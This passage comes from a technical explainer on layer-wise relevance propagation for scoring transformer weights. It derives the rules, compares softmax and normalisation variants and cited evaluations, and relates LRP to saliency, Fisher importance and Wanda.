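**The feed-forward network.** Write $F$ for the network's output. In the forward pass, $U = gW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}$, then $S = \sigma(U)$, then $F = SW_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$. The backward pass reaches the second matrix first:

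$$R(W_{\text{out}}) = \tfrac12\,W_{\text{out}} \odot \left[S^\top \frac{R(F)}{F}\right], \qquad R(S) = \tfrac12\,S \odot \left[\frac{R(F)}{F}\,W_{\text{out}}^\top\right].$$

The activation function $\sigma$ works on one number at a time, so $R(U) = R(S)$. The first matrix follows in the same way:

$$R(W_{\text{in}}) = \tfrac12\,W_{\text{in}} \odot \left[g^\top \frac{R(U)}{U}\right], \qquad R(g) = \tfrac12\,g \odot \left[\frac{R(U)}{U}\,W_{\text{in}}^\top\right].$$

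These formulas cover a feed-forward network with two matrices, like the one in GPT-2. Llama models have a third matrix whose output multiplies that of $W_{\text{in}}$ entry by entry, and this product needs its own rule, such as splitting the relevance equally between the two factors.

**Normalisation.** Relevance passes through normalisation unchanged if the method treats the number that rescales a vector as a constant, because each output entry then depends only on the matching input entry. The relevance of $g$ therefore becomes the relevance of $H + f$, and the linear rule divides it between $H$ and $f$. The attention output $f$ now has relevance both directly from the residual sum and through the feed-forward network. Liu and colleagues write $R(f)$ for both, but the two amounts have to be added before the next step, or some relevance is lost. Their list of scored parameters omits the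 learned factors that rescale each entry after normalisation.

**The attention output matrix.** The heads' outputs, set side by side, form a matrix $O$, and $f = OW_O$. This is another linear layer. With $\Lambda_f = R(f)/f$, the score is

$$R(W_O) = \tfrac12\,W_O \odot \left[O^\top \Lambda_f\right],$$

and $O$ receives the other half.

**The value matrix.** Inside head $r$, the output is $O_r = A_rV_r$, where $A_r$ holds the attention weights and $V_r = XW_{V,r}$ holds the values, computed from the normalised input $X$. The attention weights and the values both depend on the text, so each gets half of the head's relevance. The half that goes to the values then splits again between $X$ and the value matrix. With $\Lambda_{O,r} = R(O_r)/O_r$, the result is

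$$R(W_{V,r}) = \tfrac14\,W_{V,r} \odot \left[X^\top\left(A_r^\top \Lambda_{O,r}\right)\right].$$

Multiplying by $A_r^\top$ passes relevance back from each position to the value vectors of the tokens it attended to, in proportion to the attention weights.

**The query and key matrices.** The half that went to the attention weights has to pass through the softmax to the query–key scores $E_r = Q_rK_r^\top/\sqrt d$. Liu and colleagues never define $E_r$, but their constants add up if it stands for these scaled scores. They let relevance pass through the softmax unchanged, and define

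$$\Phi_r = \frac{A_r \odot \left[\Lambda_{O,r}V_r^\top\right]}{E_r} .$$

The scores are then

$$R(W_{Q,r}) = \frac{1}{8\sqrt d}\,W_{Q,r} \odot \left[X^\top \Phi_r K_r\right], \qquad R(W_{K,r}) = \frac{1}{8\sqrt d}\,W_{K,r} \odot \left[X^\top \Phi_r^\top Q_r\right].$$

The factor of one eighth comes from splitting relevance in half three times: between attention weights and values, between queries and keys, and between the matrix and its input. The $\sqrt d$ corrects for the scaling inside $E_r$.

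Dividing by $E_r$ is the weak point of this procedure, because a query–key score can be close to zero while its attention weight is well above zero, which makes $\Phi_r$ huge. The printed formulas have no stabilising constant. For this reason, Achtibat and colleagues warn against passing relevance through the softmax unchanged, and they use a different rule.

The input $X$ also receives relevance from the query, key and value paths. This relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged and is added to the relevance that $H$ already has. The total is the starting point for the block below.

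GPT-2's attention layers have biases, which receive shares of the relevance as in any linear layer. Llama rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before multiplying them. This rotation is a linear operation with fixed coefficients, so the linear rule can propagate relevance back through it.

With LoRA, the projection's output is $xW + (xM_1)M_2$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the thin matrices. Liu and colleagues score the original matrix $W$ as well as the thin ones. To apply their half-share rule, one would first divide the relevance between the two terms in proportion to their values. $M_2$ would then get half of the second term's relevance, and $M_1$ and the input would get a quarter each.

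### What halving does to earlier layers

The constants in these formulas fix the total relevance each matrix receives, whatever the text. The table gives these totals as fractions of the relevance that enters the feed-forward or attention branch. They are calculated without biases and with relevance passing through the softmax unchanged in both forms. In the full-share column, two activations that are multiplied together still share relevance equally.

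| | Full-share | Half-share |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| Passed to the feed-forward input | 1 | 1/4 |
| $W_O$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $W_V$ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| $W_Q$ and $W_K$, each | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Passed to the attention input | 1 | 1/4 |

The output matrix $W_O$ therefore holds eight times as much half-share relevance as the query matrix for any text and any model without biases. Only the distribution of relevance within a matrix and the amount that enters each branch depend on what the model computed.

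Halving also lowers scores more in earlier layers. In the small network, the half-share form multiplies the full-share scores of the output weights by ½ and those of the first-layer weights by ¼. This preserves the ranking within each layer but changes the ranking across layers. In the full-share form, the weight from $x_2$ to $h_1$ has twice the absolute score of the weight from $h_2$ to the output (2 against 1). In the half-share form, both have an absolute score of 0.5. With one more layer in between, the weight nearer the output would rank higher.

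In a plain stack of 56 matrices, the scores at the bottom would be close to zero. A transformer loses less relevance because the part that follows the residual connection doesn't pass through any weights. Suppose that each block sends a fifth of its relevance through its matrices, with all shares positive. A quarter of that fifth comes out, so 85 percent of the relevance reaches the block below. After 28 blocks, the number in Llama-3.2-3B, about 1 percent is left, whereas all of it would be left in the full-share form.

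Residual connections can also make the two forms rank weights differently, even within one matrix of a transformer. Some of the relevance that reaches an entry comes directly through residual connections, and the rest passes through later matrices. Halving shrinks only the relevance that passes through those matrices, and its share of the total varies across entries and tokens.

How much this matters depends on which weights the user compares. Hatefi and colleagues rank weights only within each row of a matrix when they compress a model. They rank individual weights across all the layers they search when looking for those behind indirect object identification, which worked better for LRP than ranking by row. Changing to half-shares would move weights in later layers up that second ranking. Liu and colleagues divide each block's scores by the largest score in that block, which removes most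 of the difference between blocks.

Full-share scores are easier to defend for ranking weights across layers. They take the activations as given, which suits the question of what a weight does in a finished model, and in the small network they equal the effect of removing the weight wherever the ReLU doesn't interfere. Half-share scores make sense for dividing credit between the text and the weights, but their discount on early layers results from how that credit is divided. Anyone who reports that important weights lie mostly in late layers should say which scores they used.

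### Pseudocode and software

The procedure below computes either form, averaged over the reference examples. An asterisk means multiplication entry by entry.

```
score[W] = 0 for every weight matrix W

for each reference example:
    run the model; keep each layer's input P and output C
    give the chosen output its starting relevance

    for each operation, from the output back to the input:
        R = all the relevance that has arrived at its result

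        linear layer, C = P W + b:
            D = R / (C + eps * sign(C))         # sign(0) = 1
            to_weight = W * (transpose(P) D)    # adds up the tokens
            to_input  = P * (D transpose(W))
            if half-share: divide both by 2
            score[W] += to_weight / number_of_examples
            add to_input to the relevance of P

        addition, c = a + b:
            add R * a / c to the relevance of a    # stabilise c
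            add R * b / c to the relevance of b    # as above

        product of two activations:
            divide each term's share equally between its factors

        activation function or normalisation:
            pass R on unchanged

        softmax:
            apply the chosen softmax rule
```

The order matters because residual connections send one result to several later operations. The program can process an operation only after every later operation that used its result has passed relevance back to it.

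Running LRP as a gradient computation avoids most of these divisions. Arras and colleagues showed how to do this for AttnLRP by changing the derivatives of a few operations. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* explains the idea for a feed-forward network. Passing relevance unchanged through an activation function $\sigma$ and then dividing by its input $u$ amounts to multiplying by $\sigma(u)/u$. Software can therefore replace the derivative of $\sigma$ with $\sigma(u)/u$ and leave the linear layers unchanged.

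For SiLU, the activation function in Llama, this ratio always lies between 0 and 1, even when $u$ is close to zero. The ratio and the derivative can have opposite signs. At $u = -2$, for example, the ratio is 0.12 and the derivative is −0.09. For a ReLU, the two are equal wherever $u$ isn't zero, so in the small network each full-share score is the weight times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

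With the altered derivatives, the software stores $P^\top(R(C)/C)$ as the gradient for a weight matrix, and multiplying this elementwise by the matrix gives the full-share scores. Gradients add up over examples, so a signed average needs only one multiplication at the end, while an average of absolute values needs one per example. For half-shares, the user has to halve both the weight scores and the gradient that each linear layer passes back to its input.

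The correct starting value for the backward pass depends on whether the library propagates relevance or gradients. The code in LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* starts from the largest logit because that version of the library propagates relevance. The gradient version starts from 1 because the logit's relevance divided by its value is 1. Starting from the logit in the gradient version would multiply each example's scores by its logit, giving examples with large logits too much influence on the average.

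LXT is the most direct choice for language models. Its documentation lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT and GPT-2 as supported, and marks Qwen 3 as experimental because that model's relevance leans towards the first token. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* describes a slower version, which applies the rules explicitly and is meant for understanding and debugging. That version's linear-layer function returns relevance for the inputs but not the weights, so computing weight scores requires an extra line of code. Becking and colleagues used Zennit, a more general library, to compute their weight scores. Hatefi and colleagues published the code for their pruning experiments as SparC3.

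LXT must be adapted for each new model design. Lee and colleagues avoid this by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Their program, DynamicLRP, covered 99.99 percent of 31,465 operations in 15 kinds of network. Its main technical problem is that splitting relevance between the two terms of an addition requires their values, which standard software discards after the forward pass because the gradient doesn't need them. DynamicLRP postpones the split until it finds stored values later in the backward pass, from which it can recompute the terms. It treats the model's parameters, like the inputs, as end points of the backward pass. autoLRP, a package from 2026, also works on single operations and needs no changes to the model, but it returns relevance only for the input.

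The small network is a good first test for any program. Full-share code should return relevance scores of 3 and −1 for the output weights and 1, 2, −2 and 1 for the first-layer weights.

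## How the propagation rules change the scores

The small network can test whether a program applies its rules correctly, but not whether the rules are good. Its output of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1. The linear rule assigns the two terms those same amounts, while division by absolute size assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. A third common rule, the γ-rule, multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, which gives more weight to terms that raise the output. With γ = 1, it assigns 2.4 and −0.4. Each pair adds up to 2, so all three rules conserve relevance.

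Conservation alone can't determine the propagation rule because it gives one equation per unit, while a unit in a language model may have thousands of inputs, each with an unknown share of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues therefore also require the division to follow the behaviour of the original function as closely as possible. Researchers can still disagree about how to handle operations that aren't weighted sums.

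Lee and colleagues compared their DynamicLRP with AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B by masking input tokens one at a time, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. They plotted the model's confidence for each order and measured the area between the two curves, which is large when a ranking separates the tokens that affect the model's confidence from those that don't. AttnLRP scored 3.73 on film reviews and 3.16 on Wikipedia text. DynamicLRP, which divides relevance at additions by absolute size and used a γ of 1 here, scored 3.18 and 2.59. DynamicLRP did better on a question-answering test with BERT, an older language model, where its top-ranked token lay inside the correct answer 58 percent of the time, against 52 percent for AttnLRP.

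### The softmax

Query and key weights affect a head's output only through the softmax, which turns the query–key scores $E$ into attention weights $A$. The propagation rule for the softmax therefore determines how much relevance the query and key weights get.

Liu and colleagues use the identity rule, $R(E_i) = R(A_i)$, which passes relevance through unchanged. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation at the actual scores:

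$$R(E_i) = E_i\left(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\right).$$

Here $i$ and $k$ run over the tokens in one row. The approximation has a constant term, which absorbs the remaining relevance much as a bias does. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax with $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ for each even when all the inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs.

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues published in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. It therefore passes no relevance back through the softmax and sends all of an attention head's relevance to the values.

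Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose values are single numbers, and the head's relevance equals its output. The table shows the total relevance of the two query–key scores under each rule. The last row shows the actual effect of setting all the head's query weights to zero, which makes both scores zero, so the head attends equally to both tokens.

| | Same values | Different values | Different values, sharp attention |
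|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Query–key scores | 2.1 and 1 | 2.1 and 1 | 11 and 1 |
| Attention weights | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | nearly 1 and 0 |
| Output | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Identity rule | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| AttnLRP rule | 0 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Stopping at the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output without the query weights | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first column, both tokens hold the same value, so the output is the same whichever token the head attends to. The identity rule still gives half of the relevance to the attention scores, as it always does, which is why the query and key matrices received fixed fractions in the earlier calculation. The query matrix therefore gets more relevance in one task than in another only when more relevance enters the attention branch.

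The AttnLRP rule is accurate in the first column but not in the third. When attention is almost entirely on one token, a small change in the scores barely changes the attention, so the rule's linear approximation assigns the scores almost no relevance. Yet removing the query weights would halve the head's output. A map made with AttnLRP can therefore underrate the query and key weights of heads that reliably pick out a single token.

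Stopping relevance propagation at the softmax gives every query and key weight a score of zero. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model will then remove all of these first, and a method that protects high-scoring weights will leave them unprotected. Value weights get twice the relevance they get under the other two rules, because the values no longer share it with the attention weights.

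### Normalisation

Doubling every entry of a vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so a linear approximation at the actual vector assigns almost no relevance to the vector as a whole. Achtibat and colleagues cite the exact figure from the CP-LRP work. If the entries have variance $v$ and the normalisation adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to it, the approximation's constant term absorbs a fraction $v/(v+\varepsilon)$ of the relevance. With $v = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance is passed back to the vector. Transformers also normalise after the last block, so almost all of the logit's relevance would be lost before it reached any of the weights that need scores. Single entries could still receive large shares, but these would cancel in the sum.

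CP-LRP and AttnLRP both avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant, which gives the identity rule that Liu and colleagues also use. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule by taking the approximation around a vector of zeros instead of the actual vector. Relevance leaving the query, key and value matrices passes through a normalisation before it reaches earlier blocks, so this rule preserves the relevance that the query and key weights in those blocks receive.

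A weight that makes one entry of the vector much larger raises the divisor, which shrinks all the other entries. Holding the divisor constant also leaves this effect out of the weight's score, however much it changes the output.

### The same function with different scores

Two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Researchers call this property implementation invariance, and LRP lacks it. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove this for AttnLRP's product rule with the function $abc$ at $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 4$. The output is 24 however the factors are grouped, but the rule splits relevance equally at each multiplication:

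| Grouping | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab)c$ | 6 (¼) | 6 (¼) | 12 (½) |
| $a(bc)$ | 12 (½) | 6 (¼) | 6 (¼) |
| Fall in output if the factor is zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP's rule for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance, so a program that treated $abc$ as a single operation would give each factor 8.

A LoRA update has the same structure when the half-share rule treats weights as factors. For example, if the input is 1, the original weight is 4, and the two thin matrices hold one number each, 2 and 3, the output is $1\times4 + (1\times2)\times3 = 10$. If the engineer has merged the update into the original weight, the layer computes $1\times10$, and the weight and the input get 5 each. If the update is still stored as two matrices, the original weight gets 2, the first thin matrix 1.5, the second 3 and the input 3.5. The layers below then have 3.5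 units of relevance to divide instead of 5, so their weights score lower even though they have not changed.

In the full-share form, merging doesn't affect the layers below, because the layer passes all 10 units to its input either way. The layer's own scores still depend on how it is stored, since the merged layer has one number to score and the unmerged layer has three. It is safest to score the weights in the form that will later be trained or deleted, and not to compare half-share maps of merged and unmerged models.

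The softmax rules also differ in how they handle the bias of GPT-2's key matrix. This bias adds the same amount to every query–key score in a row, so it doesn't change the attention weights. Under the identity rule, it still takes relevance away from the key weights. If the bias raises a score from 2 to 10, the key weights keep only a fifth of the relevance they would have received from that score. The AttnLRP rule multiplies by the score and the next step divides by it, so the key weights receive the same relevance with or without the bias. This is a good reason to prefer the AttnLRP rule to the identity rule for GPT-2.

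To see how much the grouping of matrix products matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without a softmax and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. One computed $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. The networks shared all their weights and so gave identical outputs, but AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients, a slower method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical scores for both.

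You et al. also compared the scores with leave-one-out, which removes one pixel at a time and records how far the output falls. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero (0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other). Integrated gradients, which is implementation invariant, did no better at −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee that a method's scores match the effect of removal.

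An older remedy for image networks is to merge certain normalisation layers into their neighbours before computing relevance, so that equivalent networks take the same form. You et al. suggest similarly treating larger parts of an attention layer as one operation, but they don't derive a rule for it.

### Leave-one-out, layer by layer

In a real transformer, the softmax between the two attention products prevents regrouping them. You et al. tested the softmax rule instead, on versions of BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They masked each token in turn, measured the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with the tokens' relevance. On SST, which has single sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 when propagation stopped at the softmax. On IMDB, which has full-length reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26, respectively.

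They then stopped at the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers and used AttnLRP's rule in the others:

| Layers that stop at the softmax | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You and your colleagues conclude that the softmax rule does most of its damage in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, but the IMDB results mostly don't. On IMDB, changing the rule in the last three layers lowers the correlation, and changing it in the first nine gives the best result.

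Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. If "wonderful" appears twice in a review, removing either instance may change little because the other remains. When You and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance, leave-one-out's ranking did worse on IMDB than either form of LRP. Its area between the curves, where larger is better, was 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On SST, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP (0.83 against 0.79), despite its much lower correlation with leave-one-out.

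These results all concern the relevance of inputs, not weights. The argument about grouping also applies to weights, because it is only arithmetic and half-shares treat a weight as one more factor. The softmax results apply in part. If a rule sends relevance to the wrong tokens, some of it has probably also gone through the wrong weights, at least in the layers below. But CP-LRP's success on tokens is no reason to trust the zero scores it gives the query and key weights, since deleting those weights changes the output. One could stop at the softmax when passing relevance down and still score the query and key matrices with AttnLRP's rule. This would conserve less relevance and would need testing.

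### Deletion tests and relevance patching

The first evaluation of AttnLRP, from 2024, favoured its softmax rule. Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B by replacing input tokens in order of relevance and measuring the area between the resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP and 0.12 and 0.18 for multiplying each input by its gradient. The researchers also checked whether the most relevant token lay inside the answer to a question. On Flan-T5-XL, it did in 94 percent of cases with AttnLRP and 91 percent with CP-LRP. The gap was larger on Mixtral 8x7B, which routes each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks. There, AttnLRP reached 96 percent and CP-LRP 50 percent.

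Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its additional softmax functions and the gates in its feed-forward layers, so the result is weaker evidence about the softmax inside attention. Arras and colleagues note that early LRP code for transformers, including that of the CP-LRP work, applied its rules only inside attention and had none for the activation functions of the feed-forward network. Two methods with different names may therefore differ in several rules. The comparison by You and colleagues changed only the attention step, so it isolates that step's effect better, although it used a smaller and older kind of model.

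In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the parts inside a model, which is closer to scoring weights. They used activation patching as their standard, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates this change faster by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the original and copied activations. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, which is an activation's relevance divided by its value. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

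They used 100 pairs of sentences for indirect object identification, with the two names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. They explained the difference between the names' logits. The table shows how closely attribution patching and RelP, in that order, correlate with activation patching for four of their eight models.

| | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
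| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.39, 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.55 |

RelP performed better in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Its correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, RelP selected internal features of a small model about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, using much less computation.

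Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied no special rule to attention in the name experiment, so the experiment doesn't show which softmax rule is best. The improvement comes from the rules for the other operations, mainly from holding the divisor constant in normalisation and passing relevance unchanged through activation functions. These are the rules that AttnLRP and Liu and colleagues' method share.

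The result is also relevant to weights, because a full-share score is the activation times the weight times the same kind of coefficient, taken at the unit the weight feeds. A coefficient that predicts the effect of changing a feed-forward output should also help predict the effect of changing the weights that produce it. This is an inference, because RelP measured whole activation vectors on one template-based task, and it replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, which is a milder change than deleting weights.

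### Comparing maps from two rule sets

No set of rules has performed best in every test, so anyone who publishes an importance map should compute it a second time with different rules and report how closely the top weights match. Both runs must use the same examples, explain the same output and treat negative scores the same way, or the comparison will mix the effect of the rules with other effects. The second run takes one more backward pass per example.

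AttnLRP's softmax rule and the identity rule both give scores to the query and key weights, so their maps of those weights can be compared. One way is to count how many weights in a matrix rank in the top 1 percent of both maps. In a matrix with a million weights, each map's top 1 percent contains 10,000 weights, and two unrelated rankings would share about 100 by chance. An overlap of 8,000 would mean that the choice of softmax rule matters little for that matrix, while an overlap of 500 would mean that most of the supposed task weights depend on that choice.

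Studies should report the overlap separately for each type of matrix and for early and late layers. The overlap is likely to be lowest in the query and key matrices, but a single figure for the whole model could hide this because feed-forward matrices hold most of the weights. If the map ranks weights across layers, full shares are also worth comparing with half-shares.

A 60 percent overlap between the top lists from two rule sets is hard to judge alone, because new examples would also change the lists. For a baseline, researchers can split the reference examples in half and compare the top lists from each half under one rule set. If those lists also overlap by about 60 percent, the map needs more examples to show whether the rules matter. If they overlap by 95 percent, the rules account for most of the disagreement, and the weights that rank highly under both rule sets are the better candidates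 for a removal test.

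## How relevance differs from saliency and Fisher importance

Several older scores also use a set of examples to rank a model's weights, so LRP's extra rules are justified only if LRP ranks the weights better. One of these scores exactly matches LRP in some networks but differs from it in transformers because of a handful of operations.

### Four rival scores

Let $f$ be the output to explain, such as a logit. Saliency is the size of its gradient. For one token,

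$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}\right| = \left|a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right|,$$

because the weight affects the output only through $z_j$, where $a_i$ multiplies it. Saliency measures sensitivity to a small absolute change. The weight's own value is missing from the formula, so a weight of zero can have a high saliency although deleting it changes nothing.

Weight times gradient, $w_{ij}\,\partial f/\partial w_{ij}$, keeps its sign. It measures a weight's importance by estimating how much the output would fall if the weight were set to zero, using a linear extrapolation from its current value. The estimate is exact when the output is linear in the weight over that range.

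Fisher importance considers every answer the model might give:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2\right].$$

The outer average is over the reference inputs $x$, and the inner average is over the possible answers $y$, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. The score is high when a small absolute change to the weight would alter the predicted probabilities a lot, so it also measures sensitivity. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Importance scores use only its diagonal, so they ignore how weights interact.

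Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input:

$$|w_{ij}|\cdot\lVert a_i\rVert_2 .$$

The second factor is the square root of the summed squares of input $i$ over all tokens in the reference examples. Wanda measures a weight's contribution only to the unit that the weight feeds. The score does not depend on what later layers do with that unit or on which output the user wants to explain, so it is the same for the logit of "Anna" and the logit of "Tom".

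The table compares all the scores on the small network from earlier, which has inputs 1 and 2, hidden values 3 and 1, and output 2. For the Fisher column, the output is the logit of a yes-or-no answer.

| Weight | Full-share relevance | Weight times gradient | Gradient size | Fisher | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ to output | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.945 | 3 |
| $h_2$ to output | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.105 | 1 |
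| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 1 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.420 | 2 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0.105 | 2 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.420 | 1 |

The Wanda score equals the absolute relevance in every row, but only because both output weights have an absolute value of 1. Multiplying the output weights by 5 would multiply the relevance of the first-layer weights by 5 and leave the first-layer Wanda scores unchanged.

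For a single token, Wanda and absolute relevance rank the weights within a matrix row identically. Full-share relevance is $w_{ij}a_i$ times $R_j/z_j$, and this last factor is the same for every weight that feeds unit $j$. Averaging over many tokens can make the rankings differ, because each token has its own factor.

This probably explains why Wanda and LRP performed so similarly when Hatefi and colleagues pruned Llama models row by row. In their circuit experiments, Wanda worked best when weights were ranked within rows, while LRP worked best with a single ranking across layers, where the factor matters most. LRP also concentrated its high scores on fewer of TinyLlama's weights than Wanda did.

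### Why relevance equals weight times gradient in a ReLU network

Suppose a network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, the rules use no stabilising constant, and no unit's sum is exactly zero. Then for every unit,

$$\frac{R_j}{z_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}.$$

At the output unit, the ratio of relevance to value equals the derivative of $f$ with respect to that unit. The unit's relevance and value are both $f$, so the ratio is 1, and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is also 1.

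Now take a hidden unit $j$, and suppose the equation holds for every unit $k$ that it feeds. The linear rule gives its activation $a_j$ the relevance

$$R(a_j) = \sum_k a_j w_{jk}\frac{R_k}{z_k} = a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j},$$

where the last step is the chain rule. The ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, so $R_j = R(a_j)$ and

$$\frac{R_j}{z_j} = \frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

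The fraction $a_j/z_j$ is 1 when $z_j$ is positive, because $a_j = z_j$, and 0 when $z_j$ is negative, because $a_j = 0$. The ReLU's derivative has the same values, so the right-hand side is $\partial f/\partial z_j$. The equation therefore holds one layer further down, and repeating the argument extends it to the input.

The full-share score of a weight follows directly:

$$R_{w_{ij}} = w_{ij}\,a_i\,\frac{R_j}{z_j} = w_{ij}\,a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}} .$$

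With several tokens, both sides become sums over tokens. Biases change nothing, because $z_j$ already includes them.

The weight from $x_1$ to $h_2$ is a good check because its relevance differs from the effect of removing it. A small increase in this weight raises $h_2$ by the same amount and lowers the output by the same amount, so the gradient is −1. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, which is 2, gives −2, the same as the weight's relevance. Weight times gradient therefore overstates the effect of deleting this weight, just as relevance does.

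*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved the equivalence for input scores as the stabilising constant goes to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extended the proof to other activation functions by replacing the derivative with $\sigma(u)/u$, the substitution that LXT relies on.

A large stabilising constant breaks the equality even with ReLUs. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 throughout the small network changes the first-layer scores from 1, 2, −2 and 1 to 0.92, 1.84, −1.73 and 0.87. Scores for the weights into $h_2$ shrink by a larger fraction because that unit's sum is smaller. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used this constant in every layer of a ReLU network trained on a simple chaotic system. The scores still resembled input times gradient, but the constant damped neurons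 with small sums and smoothed the result. Arras and colleagues note that the gradient implementation needs no such constant.

### Smooth activations and products

Most current language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, for which the ratio of output to input differs from the derivative. Suppose a unit has one input of 1 and a weight of −1.28. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 here, so its slope is zero and weight times gradient scores the weight at zero. The ratio is 0.22, so LRP assigns the weight the full activation of −0.28. Deleting the weight would move the activation from −0.28 to 0, so the LRP score is the correct one in this case.

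Ancona and colleagues give the general reason, which is that when $\sigma(0)=0$, the ratio $\sigma(u)/u$ is the average slope of the function between 0 and $u$. LRP therefore measures the effect of shrinking the unit's input all the way to zero, while the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change.

This interpretation fails for functions that aren't zero at zero. At an input of 0.01, softplus has a slope of about 0.5, but its ratio of output to input is about 70 because its output is 0.70. When Ancona and colleagues used softplus or sigmoid units in networks that classify handwritten digits, LRP put most of its relevance on a few pixels and gave no meaningful explanation. SiLU and GELU, the usual choices in language models, are zero at zero and avoid the problem.

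Weight times gradient and LRP also treat products of activations differently. If activations of 2 and 3 multiply to 6, multiplying each by its gradient gives both a score of 6, while AttnLRP gives each a score of 3. A path from an early layer to the output can cross many products, in the gates of the feed-forward networks and inside attention, and the ratio between the two scores doubles at each one. Weight times gradient therefore gives more credit than LRP to paths with many products.

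### Softmax and normalisation

The softmax separates some versions of LRP from the gradient but not others. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to attention weight $A_i$, and let the relevance of $A_i$ be $A_i g_i$. The AttnLRP rule then gives the query–key score $E_i$ a relevance of

$$E_i A_i\left(g_i - \sum_k A_k g_k\right).$$

Everything after $E_i$ is the ordinary gradient through a softmax, so AttnLRP is the same as input times gradient at this step, but the identity rule of Liu and colleagues is different.

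In the earlier example of a head that attends to two tokens with values 4 and 0, at attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, score times gradient assigns the query–key scores a total of 0.82. AttnLRP assigns them half as much, 0.41, because it first halves the relevance at the product of attention weights and values. When almost all the attention is on one token, both methods understate the importance of the scores.

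Normalisation causes a larger disagreement. Llama's version divides each entry of a vector by the square root of the average squared entry. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the logit is ten times the first normalised entry, which makes it 8.49.

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, with the divisor held constant | 8.49 | 0 |
| Entry times gradient | 5.43 | −5.43 |
| Fall in logit if the entry is zero | 8.49 | −5.66 |

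LRP's score for the first entry is exactly right. The second entry gets a score of zero, although removing it would shrink the divisor and raise the logit by 5.66. The gradient reflects this indirect effect but underestimates the importance of the first entry.

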